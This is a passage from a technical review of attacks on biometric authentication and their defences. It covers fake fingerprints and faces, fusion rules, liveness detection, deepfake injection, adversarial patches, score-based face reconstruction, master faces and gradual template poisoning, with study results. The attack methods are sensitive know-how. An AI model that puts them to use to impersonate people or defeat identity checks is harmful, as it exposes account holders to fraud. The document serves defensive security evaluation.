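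The model was tested on newer fakes that had not been used to build it. These were fingerprints made in materials that included Ecoflex and Play-Doh, and faces shown as warped photos, photos with holes for the eyes, or videos. The measured error rates nearly always fell within the range that the model predicted. This result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because the range runs from fakes with no impact to nearly perfect ones. A designer can use the range to see what could happen, but not to predict where in it the next attacker's fakes will fall.

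### Fusion rules that expect fakes

If the likelihood-ratio rule fails because its impostors never use fakes, the natural remedy is to include some who do. Rodrigues, Ling and Govindaraju (2009), in *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks*, proposed a rule of this kind, along with another based on fuzzy logic. The distribution for impostors becomes a mixture:

p(s | impostor) = Σ πₐ · p(s | impostor, a)

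Here a says which traits the impostor has faked, if any, and πₐ is how often that happens.

Suppose that 1% of impostors have a perfect fake fingerprint. In the earlier example, the excellent fingerprint score was 3,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors. Its ratio falls to 1 / (0.99/3,000 + 0.01), or about 97, and no fingerprint score can have a ratio above 100. The impostor with the fake fingerprint and a face ratio of 0.1 now gets 0.1 × 97 = 9.7, below the threshold of 100. A genuine user with a good picture still passes easily, with 20 × 97 = 1,940. But a genuine user whose face ratio is only 0.5, perhaps because of bad light, drops from 1,500 to about 48 and has to try again.

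Such rules generally have this drawback. Because they require reasonable evidence from both traits, they lose some of the tolerance for one bad sample that made combining traits attractive. At the same GAR, they usually accept more zero-effort impostors than an ordinary rule does.

The extended rule can also reject more genuine users while stopping few additional fakes. In Akhtar's test with silicone fingerprints and personal photos, it rejected 8.3% of genuine users at an FAR of 0.1%, compared with 4.6% for the ordinary likelihood ratio. It accepted 9.6% of the fake fingerprints, compared with 10.0%. The rejection rate varied a great deal between runs, and Akhtar left out the measure of sample quality that the 2009 rule can also use. Akhtar attributes the results to the extended rule's assumption that fakes are perfect. The designer also has to guess how often impostors will use fakes and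 how often the fakes will work, because ordinary training data contain no information about either.

In a 2016 study, Biggio and colleagues compared ten rules on the newer fakes, with every threshold set to reject 2% of genuine users. Two of the rules were new and were trained on simulated high-impact fakes instead of perfect ones. The last column of the table assumes that half of all impostors use no fake, a quarter fake the fingerprint and a quarter fake the face.

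| Fusion rule | No fake | Fake fingerprint | Fake face | All impostors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| Sum of the scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% | 9.6% |
| Lower of the two scores | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% | 17.6% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% | 10.2% |
| Extended likelihood ratio (perfect fakes) | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Likelihood ratio with simulated fakes | 0.1% | 31.9% | 3.3% | 8.8% |
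| Support vector machine with simulated fakes | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% | 9.3% |

Judging by the lower of the two scores means requiring both traits to reach the threshold, which makes the first premise of the old argument true. The rule still came last, because genuine users often have one mediocre score, and the designer has to set the threshold very low to reject only 2% of them. An impostor's own face can then sometimes reach it, so the impostor needs to fake only the fingerprint.

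Multiplying the scores (the product rule), which needs no training and doesn't account for fakes, did best overall. The differences between the leading rules are small compared with the variation between runs, so the ranking might change with other data. Biggio and colleagues point out that the product rule works well only for certain distributions of scores. Their selection procedure, which used simulated high-impact fakes, favoured the support vector machine, which would be a good choice if fake fingerprints were the main threat.

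A system that collects more than two samples can limit the effect of a fake by taking the median of the scores instead of the average. If four samples score 0.1 and a fake scores 0.9, the average is 0.26 but the median is still 0.1. *Robust multimodal face and fingerprint fusion in the presence of spoofing attacks* (Wild, Radu and colleagues, 2016) combined four fingerprints and one face from each of 85 virtual users and replaced between one and five of the samples with fakes. With the average, the equal error rate (EER) rose from 0% without fakes to 2.32% with one and 12.24% with five. With the median, it was 0.42% without fakes, 0.87% with one and 1.20% with two. The median doesn't help a system that combines only two scores, because the median of two numbers is their average.

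In these tests, faking the face did more damage than faking the fingerprint. With averaged scores, a single fake face raised the EER to 7.33%, while a single fake fingerprint raised it only to 1.19%. Akhtar's experiments had the opposite result. Wild and colleagues caution that their face data were of poor quality. Still, the contrast shows that a designer cannot assume that the trait needing the most protection in one system will also need the most in another.

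### Detecting the fake itself

Fusion rules use only scores, so a good enough fake will always defeat them. Presentation attack detection, which older papers call liveness detection, instead checks the sample for evidence that it is fake. Some detectors measure signs of life, such as a pulse. Others analyse the image for the texture of paper, the flatness of a screen or the loss of fine detail in a copied fingerprint.

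The international standard ISO/IEC 30107 defines how to measure them. A detector can make two kinds of mistake, and each has its own rate:

- attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) = fakes of one type that the detector takes for real ÷ all fakes of that type
- bona fide presentation classification error rate (BPCER) = real samples that the detector takes for fakes ÷ all real samples

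The APCER is calculated separately for each type of fake because an attacker will choose the type that works. Suppose a detector misses 1 of 100 printed photos and 5 of 10 masks. It misses 5.5% of the fakes overall, but an attacker with a mask gets past it half the time.

Neither rate measures how often an impostor gets in, because a fake also has to pass the matcher. The standard defines a separate measure for the whole system, the impostor attack presentation accept rate. If the detector misses 20% of masks and the matcher accepts 30% of those, the rate is 6%. NIST's 7% limit for presentation attacks refers to this measure. Chingovska (2015) likewise argues for evaluating verification and detection together, with genuine users, zero-effort impostors and fakes in the same test.

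The simplest way to use a detector is to reject every sample it flags. This works badly when a system collects many samples. If the detector wrongly flags 10% of real samples and its mistakes are independent, a genuine user who submits five will have at least one rejected 41% of the time. Wild and colleagues estimated an EER of about 22% for this approach in their five-sample system.

Treating the detector's output as a second score gave much better results. Each sample becomes a point with two coordinates, how well it matches and how real it looks. The system finds the median point, discards samples far from it, averages the rest and makes one decision. The EER was 0.47% without fakes and stayed between 0.81% and 1.81% with one to five fakes. When all five samples are fake, the median is also computed from fakes, so the protection must come mainly from the detector.

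Matching scores can also help detect fakes, which tend to match less well than real traits. When Wild and colleagues took the matching score into account, the error rate of their fake-fingerprint detector fell from 18.4% to 13.9%.

### Fakes that the detector has not seen

Like a spam filter, a detector that learns from examples can train only on past attacks. Wild and colleagues' fingerprint detector was 84% accurate on data for which the best entry in a 2013 competition had reached 68.8%. But they trained it on left hands and tested it on right hands from the same collection, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would detect fakes made from a material not in the collection. They note that detectors based on image analysis depend heavily on the materials and sensors they were developed with.

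In 2023, NIST tested 82 programs for detecting attacks on face recognition, submitted by 45 developers. The programs used ordinary images, without special hardware, and their performance varied widely by type of attack. Some caught two or three of the nine types well, but none caught all nine.

A low APCER for every type of fake in a laboratory's collection therefore applies only to that collection. The designer can make the test more demanding by leaving one type of fake out of the training data and measuring the APCER on it. The designer can also use the model of imperfect fakes to estimate how much damage an undetected fake could do once it reached the matcher.

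### Digital injection

All the attacks described so far require an object that a sensor can capture. Digital injection bypasses the sensor by sending data directly to the system, such as a recording of the victim or a deepfake, a video in which a neural network gives the attacker the victim's face.

An attacker who injects video controls every pixel, and so can do more than one who shows a photograph to the camera. Many detectors check for traces of paper, screens or masks, which an injected video need not contain. Asking the user to turn their head or blink defeats a still picture, but may not defeat a deepfake that follows the attacker's own movements in real time.

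The attack is more realistic when the attacker controls the sensor. At an office door, the attacker would have to open the reader and reach its wiring. When a bank lets new customers prove their identity from home, the camera is part of their own phone or computer, which they may have tampered with.

Chinese prosecutors described a case of this kind in 2021. Two people in Shanghai had turned photographs they bought into videos of moving faces and fed them to a tax authority's face recognition system through phones with hijacked cameras. They used the false identities to issue fake invoices worth about 500 million yuan, or $76 million. A test for paper or screens in front of the camera would not have detected the attack, because the videos bypassed the camera.

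ISO/IEC 30107 does not cover injection attacks, because it deals with what someone presents to the sensor. In 2024 the European standards organisation CEN published a separate specification, CEN/TS 18099, for testing defences against them. A system can check that the video comes from a real camera on an unmodified device, have the device sign the data as it captures them, or search the video for traces of artificial generation. The first two methods resemble ordinary computer security and do not depend on how convincing the video is. Searching for traces is another classification problem, and new video generators can defeat the classifier just as new materials defeat detectors of fake fingerprints.

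Injection also weakens the case for combining traits. The simulations with one fake at a time were based on the assumption that an attacker has to fake each trait separately. If the same phone records both the face and the voice, an attacker who controls the phone can replace both at once and satisfy even a fusion rule that requires good evidence from each.

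## How much the attacker must know

An attacker with a photograph of the victim can print it and hope that it matches, but one who also knows how the system compares faces can calculate in advance which picture will score highest. Attackers can often get this knowledge by downloading the same software, buying the same service or studying the system's responses. A designer therefore needs to know how much each piece of knowledge helps an attacker, and which defences still work once the attacker knows about them.

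### Several photographs and a known matcher

The 2015 review by Biggio and colleagues considers a face verifier that stores several pictures of each user and accepts a new picture if its average similarity to them is high enough. The attacker knows the feature extractor, the matcher and the averaging rule. The attacker also has n photographs of the victim, perhaps from a social network, but not the stored pictures. As Russu sets out the attack, the attacker uses the photographs in place of the unknown templates and looks for the face

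x* = arg max (1/n) Σ exp(−‖x − x̂ⱼ‖)

x̂ⱼ is the features of photograph j, and ‖x − x̂ⱼ‖ is their distance from the features x of a candidate face. The exponential turns this distance into a similarity between 0 and 1. The attacker changes x in small steps, each in the direction that most raises the average similarity, then converts the result back into a picture and prints it.

In Russu's example, three photographs of the victim scored 0.52, 0.46 and 0.56, and the computed face scored 0.63. This is a single case with a simple feature extractor, so it does not show how often the method would get an impostor accepted.

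Combining photographs probably helps because lighting and expression vary from one to the next, and these differences partly cancel out in the combined face. Suppose every picture, including the stored template, lies at distance r from the victim's average face, in unrelated directions. A single photograph is then √2 · r, or about 1.41r, from the template, while the average of three photographs is √(1 + 1/3) · r, or about 1.15r, from it.

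Keeping this matcher secret would achieve little. It uses principal component analysis, which is linear, so averaging well-aligned photographs pixel by pixel also averages their features. An attacker can do that without knowing the matcher. Presentation attack detection is a better defence because the computed face is still presented as a print, but a well-informed attacker may be able to calculate how to deceive the detector too.

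### Adversarial examples against a known network

An adversarial example is an input with small, calculated changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Hafemann and colleagues used a standard method of computing them in their study of signatures. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖ + c · f(X + δ)

X is the original picture and ‖δ‖ is the size of the change. The penalty f falls as the classifier's output moves towards the decision the attacker wants. The constant c balances keeping the change small against making the attack succeed, and the attacker searches for the smallest c at which the attack still succeeds. An attacker who knows the network can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect f, then repeatedly adjust all the pixels together.

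The signature systems extracted features with a neural network and trained an SVM for each user. When the attacker had perfect knowledge, this attack got every genuine signature rejected and about 95% of other people's signatures accepted. The typical change to a pixel, on a scale of 0 to 255, was about 1.4 for a rejection and more than 6 for an acceptance.

These attacks changed digital images. To deceive a camera, the attacker has to confine the changes to something they can wear or hold. The survey *Face De-Identification* (2026) credits Sharif and colleagues with founding this line of research in 2016, when they put calculated patterns on the frames of glasses. In the formula, δ is then zero outside the frames but can be large within them. The glasses could stop the system from recognising the wearer or make it mistake the wearer for someone else.

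*Adversarial Camouflage* (2026) notes that glasses and stickers gave significant results, but that they are sensitive to how the camera captures them and most people would struggle to make good enough copies. Researchers have since put patterns on fabric masks, projected them onto faces with light, and 3D-printed surfaces to wear on the face. According to *Face De-Identification*, the 3D surfaces evaded four commercial services for detecting fakes, two mobile systems and two access control systems. A detector that checks whether a face is flat like a photograph would not help against these surfaces.

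The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which the designer trains the network on the most damaging version of each picture. In symbols, the designer chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of

max J(X + δ, y; θ), over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where J measures the network's error, y is the correct answer and ε is the largest change the designer plans for. Hafemann and colleagues found that this raised the typical change needed to get another person's signature accepted from 6.0 to 10.8. The attack still succeeded 98% of the time. Adversarial training does not depend on secrecy, but here it only made the attack more conspicuous. That helps if a bank clerk looks at the signature, and is of little use if nobody does.

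Hafemann and colleagues also tried erasing faint marks from the image before classifying it. This cut the share of other people's signatures accepted from 99% to zero, but only because the attacker had not expected it. An attacker who knows about the filter can restrict the changes to pixels dark enough to survive it. When the filter was combined with the adversarially trained network, 45% of the attacks still worked, probably because the larger changes survived the filter.

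### Attacks through a surrogate model

An attacker who cannot get the target's network can compute the attack on a surrogate model and hope that it also fools the target. Hafemann and colleagues tested this with two levels of limited knowledge. In the first, the attacker had the feature extractor but had to train a substitute for the victim's classifier on different signatures, including some of the victim's. In the second, the attacker also had to train a substitute feature extractor, using the same design but other people's signatures.

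| Result of the attack | Perfect knowledge | Own classifier | Own classifier and feature extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine signature rejected (many small steps) | 100% | 92% | 9% |
| Genuine signature rejected (one large step) | 98% | 98% | 64% |
| Another person's signature accepted (many small steps) | 95% | 75% | 0% |
| Skilled forgery accepted (many small steps) | 100% | 83% | 2% |

The attack that was strongest with perfect knowledge transferred worst, perhaps because its changes fitted the surrogate too closely. Impersonation almost stopped working when the attacker lacked the feature extractor. In object recognition, attacks often transfer between networks trained on different pictures of the same kinds of object, but two signature networks trained on different people have learned to separate different classes.

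Transfer worked much better against detectors of fake fingerprints. Casula, Orrù and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Fingerprint Presentation Attacks Based on an Adversarial Approach*, trained their own detector and altered copies of fingerprints until it classified them as real. They then made physical fakes and presented them to eight systems from competitions in 2019 and 2021, without using any knowledge of how those systems worked. In the worst case, 93% of the fakes got past the detector, and 37% both passed it and matched the victim. Other systems were much less vulnerable.

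The attacker in this study started with a copy of the victim's fingerprint, so only the part of the attack that fooled the detector had to transfer. This is probably easier than transferring an impersonation, because every detector has to separate the same two classes, real and fake.

Some of the altered fakes scored as high as real fingers, so a threshold strict enough to stop them would also reject genuine users. The designer could train the detector on altered fakes, but making them takes time and skill. Casula and colleagues also warn of a "vicious circle" in which attackers adapt again.

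For face recognition, *Face De-Identification* describes making attacks transfer to unknown commercial systems as a central difficulty. However, *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* (2025) reports a printed patch that was developed by querying one model and also deceived another. In *Ghost Attack*, Fitzsimmons and Czajka (2026) carried out physical impersonation with an image of the victim and no knowledge of the model.

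Adversarial training can make attacks harder to transfer. In the signature study, it reduced the success of the one-step attack from 64% to 22% when the attacker had to train both the classifier and the feature extractor. An attacker with perfect knowledge could still use the stronger attack to get every genuine signature rejected.

### When the system reveals matching scores

Some systems return the matching score along with the decision, or leak it over an insecure connection. An attacker can then use hill climbing. They start from any face, make small changes, and keep those that raise the score until it reaches the acceptance threshold. This requires no picture of the victim and no knowledge of the matcher. The attacker can use the final face to impersonate the victim, and it may also reveal what the victim looks like, which violates their privacy. *Darker than Black-Box* (2021) recovered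 recognisable faces using only similarity scores.

Rounding the scores is an obvious defence, but an attacker who knows about it can get around it. If a system rounds to the nearest 0.1, the attacker cannot tell that a change raised the score from 0.52 to 0.53. But a rise from 0.549 to 0.551 changes the displayed score from 0.5 to 0.6. The attacker can therefore adjust the face until its score is near a point where the rounded score changes, then test small changes there. Russu reports that Adler had already shown that rounding is ineffective against search methods adapted to it.

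Adding random noise to the scores has a similar weakness. If the system draws new noise for every answer, the attacker can submit the same picture repeatedly and average the scores. A hundred repetitions reduce the noise to a tenth. Rounding and noise both make the attacker submit more queries, so they are useful mainly when the system also limits attempts.

Earlier attacks of this type needed at least 4,000 queries, according to Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*. Their own attack needs 100. It treats each score as a measurement of the victim's position relative to a known face:

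sᵢ ≈ xᵢ · y

Here y is the victim's embedding, xᵢ is the embedding of the i-th submitted picture, and their product is the similarity score. If embeddings had only two dimensions, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 against two reference faces with perpendicular embeddings would place the victim's embedding at exactly (0.8, 0.6). Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions, so 100 scores give only an estimate, which another neural network turns into a picture. The attacker computes the xᵢ with a surrogate model. This works because two faces that are close in one well-trained face recognition network's embeddings are usually close in another's.

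Strict thresholds had defeated an earlier attack that used 100 queries, but they gave much less protection against the new one. On a commercial service, at a threshold recommended for law enforcement, the new attack succeeded against more than 92% of the people tested. On several freely available models, with thresholds set for one false match in a million, it succeeded against 33% to 89% of people.

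Kim and colleagues point out that a provider can often detect hill climbing because each query depends on the previous answer. Their attack fixes its pictures in advance, so it does not leave this pattern. Withholding the scores is a stronger defence. It removes information the attack requires, so it works even if the attacker knows about it. A limit on attempts also remains effective, since genuine users have no reason to submit 100 different faces.

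These limits don't help once someone has stolen the template. In most of the earlier studies that Kim and colleagues list, face recognition systems set to a false match rate of 0.1% accepted between 94% and 98% of faces reconstructed from templates.

### When the system reveals only its decision

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, dropped the assumption that the attacker has perfect knowledge of the classifier. They asked how an attacker who sees only decisions can get a malicious item through at the lowest cost. If a(x) is the cost of turning the original item into x, the attacker wants to find

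min a(x), over all x that the classifier accepts

using a reasonable number of queries. The attacker starts with one item that the classifier blocks and one that it accepts. For a classifier that adds up weighted measurements, the attack works as follows:

1. Test the point halfway between the two items, then halve the remaining interval again and again to find where the decision changes.
2. Starting just on the blocked side of that boundary, change one feature at a time and find out how far it has to move to change the decision. The larger a feature's weight, the shorter the distance, so the distances reveal the relative weights.
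3. Return to the original malicious item and change only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost, until the classifier accepts the item.

One feature is enough because every unit of change to it has the same effect and the same cost. Suppose an item's score has to fall by 2.5. A feature with weight 2 must change by 1.25 units, which costs 1.25 if each unit costs 1. A feature with weight 0.5 must change by 5 units, but this costs only 1 if each unit costs 0.2. Changing the second feature costs less however far the score has to fall.

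Halving an interval ten times locates a boundary to within about a thousandth of the interval's original length, so a classifier with 100 features would take roughly 1,000 queries. With continuous features, the attacker can get as close to the minimum cost as they like. Lowd and Meek also developed a method for yes-or-no features, such as whether an email contains a particular word, and tested their algorithms on spam data. Rubinstein and Huang, in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to classifiers for which either the accepted or the rejected inputs form a convex region, one without dents or holes. For these classifiers, the number of queries grows only polynomially with the number of features.

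A matcher that accepts everything within a fixed distance of a template has such a region. But the method needs an accepted item to start from. A spammer can use any legitimate email, whereas an impostor who has an accepted sample has already succeeded. The theory is therefore more relevant to someone who wants to avoid recognition, or who has been accepted once and wants to learn more about the template.

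Hafemann and colleagues' results fit this distinction. A method that used only the systems' decisions made the neural network systems reject nearly all genuine signatures. It got none of the other people's signatures and fewer than 4% of the skilled forgeries accepted.

### Random inputs

An impostor without an accepted sample has to guess. The false acceptance rate (FAR) gives the chance of success only for guesses that are samples from real people. An attacker who can send data directly to the matcher can submit random numbers instead.

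Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, measured how often systems accept random inputs. They scaled every feature to lie between 0 and 1 and defined the acceptance region as the set of feature vectors that the system accepts. The volume of this region equals the probability that the system accepts a random vector. Suppose a system measures one feature, and all the user's samples lie below 0.5 while everyone else's lie above it. A classifier with its boundary at 0.5 has an FAR of zero, but it accepts half of all random inputs.

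The study covered faces, voices, gait and touchscreen swipes, with four types of classifier for each. In 9 of the 16 combinations, the acceptance rate for random vectors exceeded the equal error rate. The table shows some of the results, including those for a defence that adds random vectors to the training data.

| System | FAR | Random vectors accepted | FAR with defence | Random vectors accepted with defence |
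|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, random forest | 3% | 78% | 3% | 0% |
| Face, linear SVM | 5% | 15% | 6.5% | 11% |
| Swipes, linear SVM | 32.5% | 49% | 34% | 1% |
| Voice, random forest | 4% | 1% | 4% | 0% |

In the worst case, an attacker who knew only the number of features and their range would need fewer than two attempts on average. (A random forest combines the decisions of many simple classifiers.)

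Real faces occupy a minute part of the space of possible feature vectors, and training penalises a classifier only for mistakes on the samples it receives. The classifier can therefore assign large areas of the remaining space to the user without any effect on its measured error. Zhao and colleagues added random vectors labelled as impostors to the training data, so that training would also penalise the classifier for accepting vectors from these areas.

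A well-informed attacker could respond by choosing another kind of random input, and Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this can work. One face system accepted 12% of images made of random pixels, and 14% after training with random feature vectors. The rate fell to zero only when the researchers also added features from random images to the training data.

Systems that compare a sample with a template by distance are less vulnerable, because they accept only inputs close to the template. In a test with artificial data, one such system accepted almost no random vectors, although it made more errors on ordinary samples. The 78% figure therefore applies to systems that train a separate classifier for each user, and only if the attacker can bypass the sensor. It does not apply to the many face verifiers that compare embeddings by distance.

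### Guessing a protected template

Limits on attempts work only while the attacker has to go through the system. Someone who steals a template, even a protected one, may be able to test guesses on their own computer. *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* (Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman, 2020) demonstrated this for a common type of protection.

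A fuzzy commitment hides a biometric string of bits, b, while tolerating small differences between samples. At enrolment, the system picks a random codeword c from an error-correcting code, a set of strings so different from one another that a few wrong bits can be corrected. It stores z = b ⊕ c, where ⊕ marks the positions in which two strings differ. It also stores a hash of c, which can be used to check a candidate codeword but not to recover c. A new sample b′ gives z ⊕ b′, which is c with errors wherever b′ differs from b. The system corrects the errors and accepts the user if the hash of the result matches the stored hash.

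For example, a code might have only two codewords, 000 and 111. If b is 101 and c is 111, the system stores z = 010. A slightly different sample, 100, gives 010 ⊕ 100 = 110, which the system corrects to 111, so the user gets in. A very different sample, 010, gives 000, whose hash does not match.

A thief who has z and the hash can run the same check on any number of faces. Keller and colleagues tried 5,449 strangers' faces on 300 accounts, with the system set to an FAR of 0.1%. They opened 289 accounts, or 96%. If every account had been equally easy to open, they would have expected to open 99.6%. They opened fewer because some faces match many strangers and others hardly any.

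One successful guess also reveals the exact template. In the example, the guess 100 is wrong in one bit, but it still leads to c = 111, and z ⊕ c gives the original b, 101. Keller and colleagues then used neural networks to estimate the embedding from the bits and to reconstruct a face from the embedding. In the simplest case, the same system accepted more than 78% of the reconstructed faces. In the hardest, with a different feature extractor and a different picture of the victim at enrolment, the success rate was still 50 to 120 times the FAR. A theft from one system can therefore put the same person's accounts on other systems at risk.

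The FAR of 0.1% made guessing easy. At a FAR of one in a million, 5,449 guesses would open an average account only about 0.5% of the time, and the thief would need roughly 700,000 faces for an even chance. The thief can take as long as necessary, though. A cancellable template whose key is stored elsewhere would prevent such guessing while the key stayed secret.

### Master prints and master faces

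An attacker who knows nothing about the victim and cannot steal a template can still choose guesses that match unusually many people. Roy, Memon and Ross studied such "master prints" in 2017 for systems that use partial fingerprints. A small sensor reads only part of a finger, which is less distinctive than the whole, and a phone may store many partial prints for one owner. Suppose a phone stores 12, allows five attempts and has a false match rate of 0.1% per comparison. If the 60 comparisons were independent, a stranger's ordinary finger would get in about 6% of the time, and a print chosen because it matches many people should do better.

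A master face is the equivalent for face recognition. In *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021) suggest that master faces come from crowded areas of the embedding space, where one face is close to many others. The faces generally remained effective in simulated presentation attacks.

Researchers disagree about how well master faces work on people and systems other than those used to make them. *Generating Master Faces for Use in Performing Wolf Attacks* (2020) found that they worked on others in some cases. *On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (2022) criticised earlier work for using older recognition models and small tests, and found that master faces did about as well as zero-effort impostors on a different model. *Generalized Attacks on Face Verification Systems* (2023) reported that ten faces made to match a group of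 2,500 people matched 60% to 66% of them, and 57% to 58% of 2,500 others.

These results are compatible if master faces work well on new people but poorly on new models. The 2023 test changed the people, while the negative result from 2022 concerned a change of model. If this explanation is right, an attacker needs information about the target's model even when they need none about the victim.

In *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks*, Paik and Hwang (2026) found a way to get that information legally. Many companies use a commercial face matching service and disclose which one. An attacker can buy access to the same service, submit pairs of pictures, and use the scores to work out how the service arranges faces relative to one another. The attacker can then select a set of faces that together match as many people as possible. For no more than $100, Paik and Hwang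 raised the success rate to between 1.75 and 9.5 times that of zero-effort impostors, within 5 to 30 attempts on each account.

The risk to any one account remains small. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, a zero-effort impostor with 30 attempts succeeds about 0.03% of the time, and 9.5 times that is less than 0.3%. But an attacker who tried 100,000 accounts could get into as many as 285 instead of 30. A limit on attempts per account does not prevent this, so the operator also has to watch for similar faces across many accounts. Presentation attack detection can help too, but according to the 2020 study, detectors may miss master faces made from unfamiliar data.

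### Whether a secret model protects a system

Keeping the model secret makes some attacks harder. It almost eliminated impersonation in the signature study, and it probably explains why master faces failed on unfamiliar models. Assuming that attackers know the algorithm, as Huang and colleagues advise, may therefore make a system look weaker than it would be against most real impostors.

But secrecy is unreliable as the main defence, because attackers may not need the model's parameters. The 100-query attack uses only scores and a surrogate, and in the fingerprint study, people who knew nothing about the detectors made fakes that deceived them. A company that buys its matcher from a commercial service cannot stop other customers from using it. The designer also cannot predict how well an attack will transfer, because that depends on which surrogate the attacker chooses.

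Recovering from a leak also takes a lot of work. A new feature extractor produces embeddings that do not match the old templates, so the operator has to recompute every template from stored pictures or ask every user to enrol again. Replacing a key is much easier if the designer has planned for it. It makes more sense to rely on secrets the operator can change, and to limit the number of attempts and the information the system gives in each answer. These limits still help when the attacker knows about them.

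## Why a system that keeps learning needs a different attacker model

The attacks described so far leave the victim's template unchanged, so the attacker has to produce a sample that matches it. If a system updates its templates during use, an attacker can instead change the victim's template gradually until it matches the attacker's own face. The framework can describe this attack, but the designer has to adjust several parts of it because every sample the system learns from changes the classifier.

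### Template self-update

A self-updating system treats samples from daily use as new training data, so users don't have to enroll again when their faces change. *Why template self-update should work in biometric authentication systems?* (Roli, 2012) describes a system that adds a sample to the user's stored data if the sample's matching score exceeds an update threshold. Designers set this threshold very high to keep impostors' samples out, for example at a level that no impostor in the test data reached. Roli reports that the method has been effective for many biometrics.

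Even with a strict threshold, the template can follow a slow change in the user's appearance. Each small update brings it closer to how the user looks now, so slightly different pictures then meet the threshold too. An attacker can exploit the same mechanism.

In their 2012 poisoning paper, Biggio and colleagues used a simple face verifier whose template is a centroid, the average of the features of n enrolment pictures. The matching score depends on the distance between a new sample x and the centroid c:

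s(x, c) = 1 / (1 + ‖x − c‖)

Suppose the acceptance threshold is 0.4 and the update threshold is 0.5. The system then accepts samples up to a distance of 1/0.4 − 1 = 1.5 from the centroid, but learns only from those within 1/0.5 − 1 = 1. A picture at distance 1.2 opens the door and leaves the template unchanged. A picture at distance 0.8 opens the door and also moves the centroid to

c′ = c + (x − c)/n

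With a finite window, n keeps its original value, so every new sample has the same weight when it is added and older ones gradually lose influence. With an infinite window, n grows by one before each update, so all past samples count equally and each new one has less effect than the one before it.

The choice between a finite and an infinite window also affects honest users. Suppose a woman starts wearing glasses, which shifts all her pictures by the same amount, but not beyond the update distance. After ten updates, the centroid has moved 65% of the way to her new appearance with a finite window of n = 10, 50% with an infinite window that started with ten samples, and 9% with an infinite window that had already averaged 100 samples.

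### How updating changes the attacker model

In a system with self-update, presenting a single fake can be both an evasion attack and a poisoning attack, because the system scores the fake and then learns from it if the score is high enough. Every poisoning sample must therefore first succeed as an evasion attack, and it must pass a stricter threshold than the one for granting access.

This changes how the designer describes the attacker's capability. In the intrusion detector example, the attacker could add only a limited share of the training packets but could give them any content. Here the main limit is distance, because the system ignores any sample too far from the current template. The attacker can't edit or delete stored data and can only add to it by getting samples accepted.

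An attacker who wants to get in has to move the template towards their own face, while one who wants to lock the victim out can move it in any direction, as long as it ends up far enough from the victim's face. Getting in may also lock the victim out, since a template that resembles the attacker may no longer match its owner.

The attacker's strategy becomes an ordered sequence, because a fake that the system would learn from at the tenth step might be too far from the template at the first. The attack samples are no longer independent draws from one distribution, so Biggio and colleagues modified their 2014 procedure for building data sets. The designer first decides the class of every sample and whether the attacker made it, then draws all the untouched samples, and finally constructs the attack samples one at a time.

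When a template changes after every login, the designer's simulation also has to replay the whole sequence of samples in order and apply both thresholds at every step. The victim may log in between two fakes, and her sample pulls the centroid back. The attacker's next fake, computed for the old position, may then miss the update threshold. An attacker who knew the template exactly may have only an estimate a few days later.

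An attack's success also depends on how long it takes. The designer needs to know the attacker's acceptance rate after each fake, and also the victim's, because a victim who is repeatedly rejected may complain. Each fake also gives a guard or an automatic detector another chance to notice the attack. If each fake independently has a 5% chance of being noticed, an attacker has a 77% chance of submitting five fakes unnoticed, a 36% chance of submitting 20, and only a 3% chance of submitting 68. The objective function should include this risk, or at least the number of fakes. Otherwise, a quick attack and a very slow one would score the same if both ended with the same template.

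### Gradual change and gradual attack

As a person ages, each new sample is also close to the last, while later samples are far from the first. The update rule checks only how far one sample lies from the current centroid, so it cannot distinguish ageing from a gradual attack. A longer record might reveal a difference, because a poisoned template moves steadily towards another person's face. But growing a beard or losing a lot of weight can also change a face quickly and in one direction.

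To simulate both kinds of change with the 2014 framework, the designer lets the distribution of untouched samples drift and makes the distribution of attack samples depend on it at each moment. Biggio and colleagues also distinguish drift tests, which measure how quickly a classifier recovers after the data have changed, from security evaluations, which look for damaging attacks before deployment. A self-updating verifier needs both, because an update rule that recovers quickly from a change may also learn quickly from fakes.

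Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, studied gradual poisoning of a network monitor. The monitor uses principal component analysis to learn which variations in traffic across a large network are normal, and raises an alarm when traffic departs from them. An attacker who plans to flood one route first adds extra traffic to it while the monitor is collecting training data, so that the monitor learns to treat large variations there as normal.

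*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) reports that the monitor missed 3.67% of the floods without poisoning. To raise this to 50% within a single training week, the attacker had to increase average traffic on the route by roughly 18%. In a "Boiling Frog" attack, the attacker starts by adding a small amount of traffic and increases it every week. With weekly growth of 5%, the monitor missed half the floods after three weeks, and with growth of 15% it missed more than 70%.

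The monitor also screened each week's training data, but it rejected a significant part of the added traffic only in the first weeks of the fastest attack. After that, the data it had already learned from made the new additions look normal. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, had already found that using more principal components did not help. Replacing PCA with a variant less sensitive to outliers roughly halved the success of one-week attacks.

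Nelson tested the gradual attack on simulated traffic whose statistical pattern stayed the same from week to week. Six months of real traffic had varied so much that the monitor often performed poorly even without an attacker. The attack therefore worked under conditions that favoured the monitor. The simulation does not show how many weeks the attack would take on a real network, where natural changes could hide the added traffic but could also undo part of its effect.

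### How many samples the attack needs

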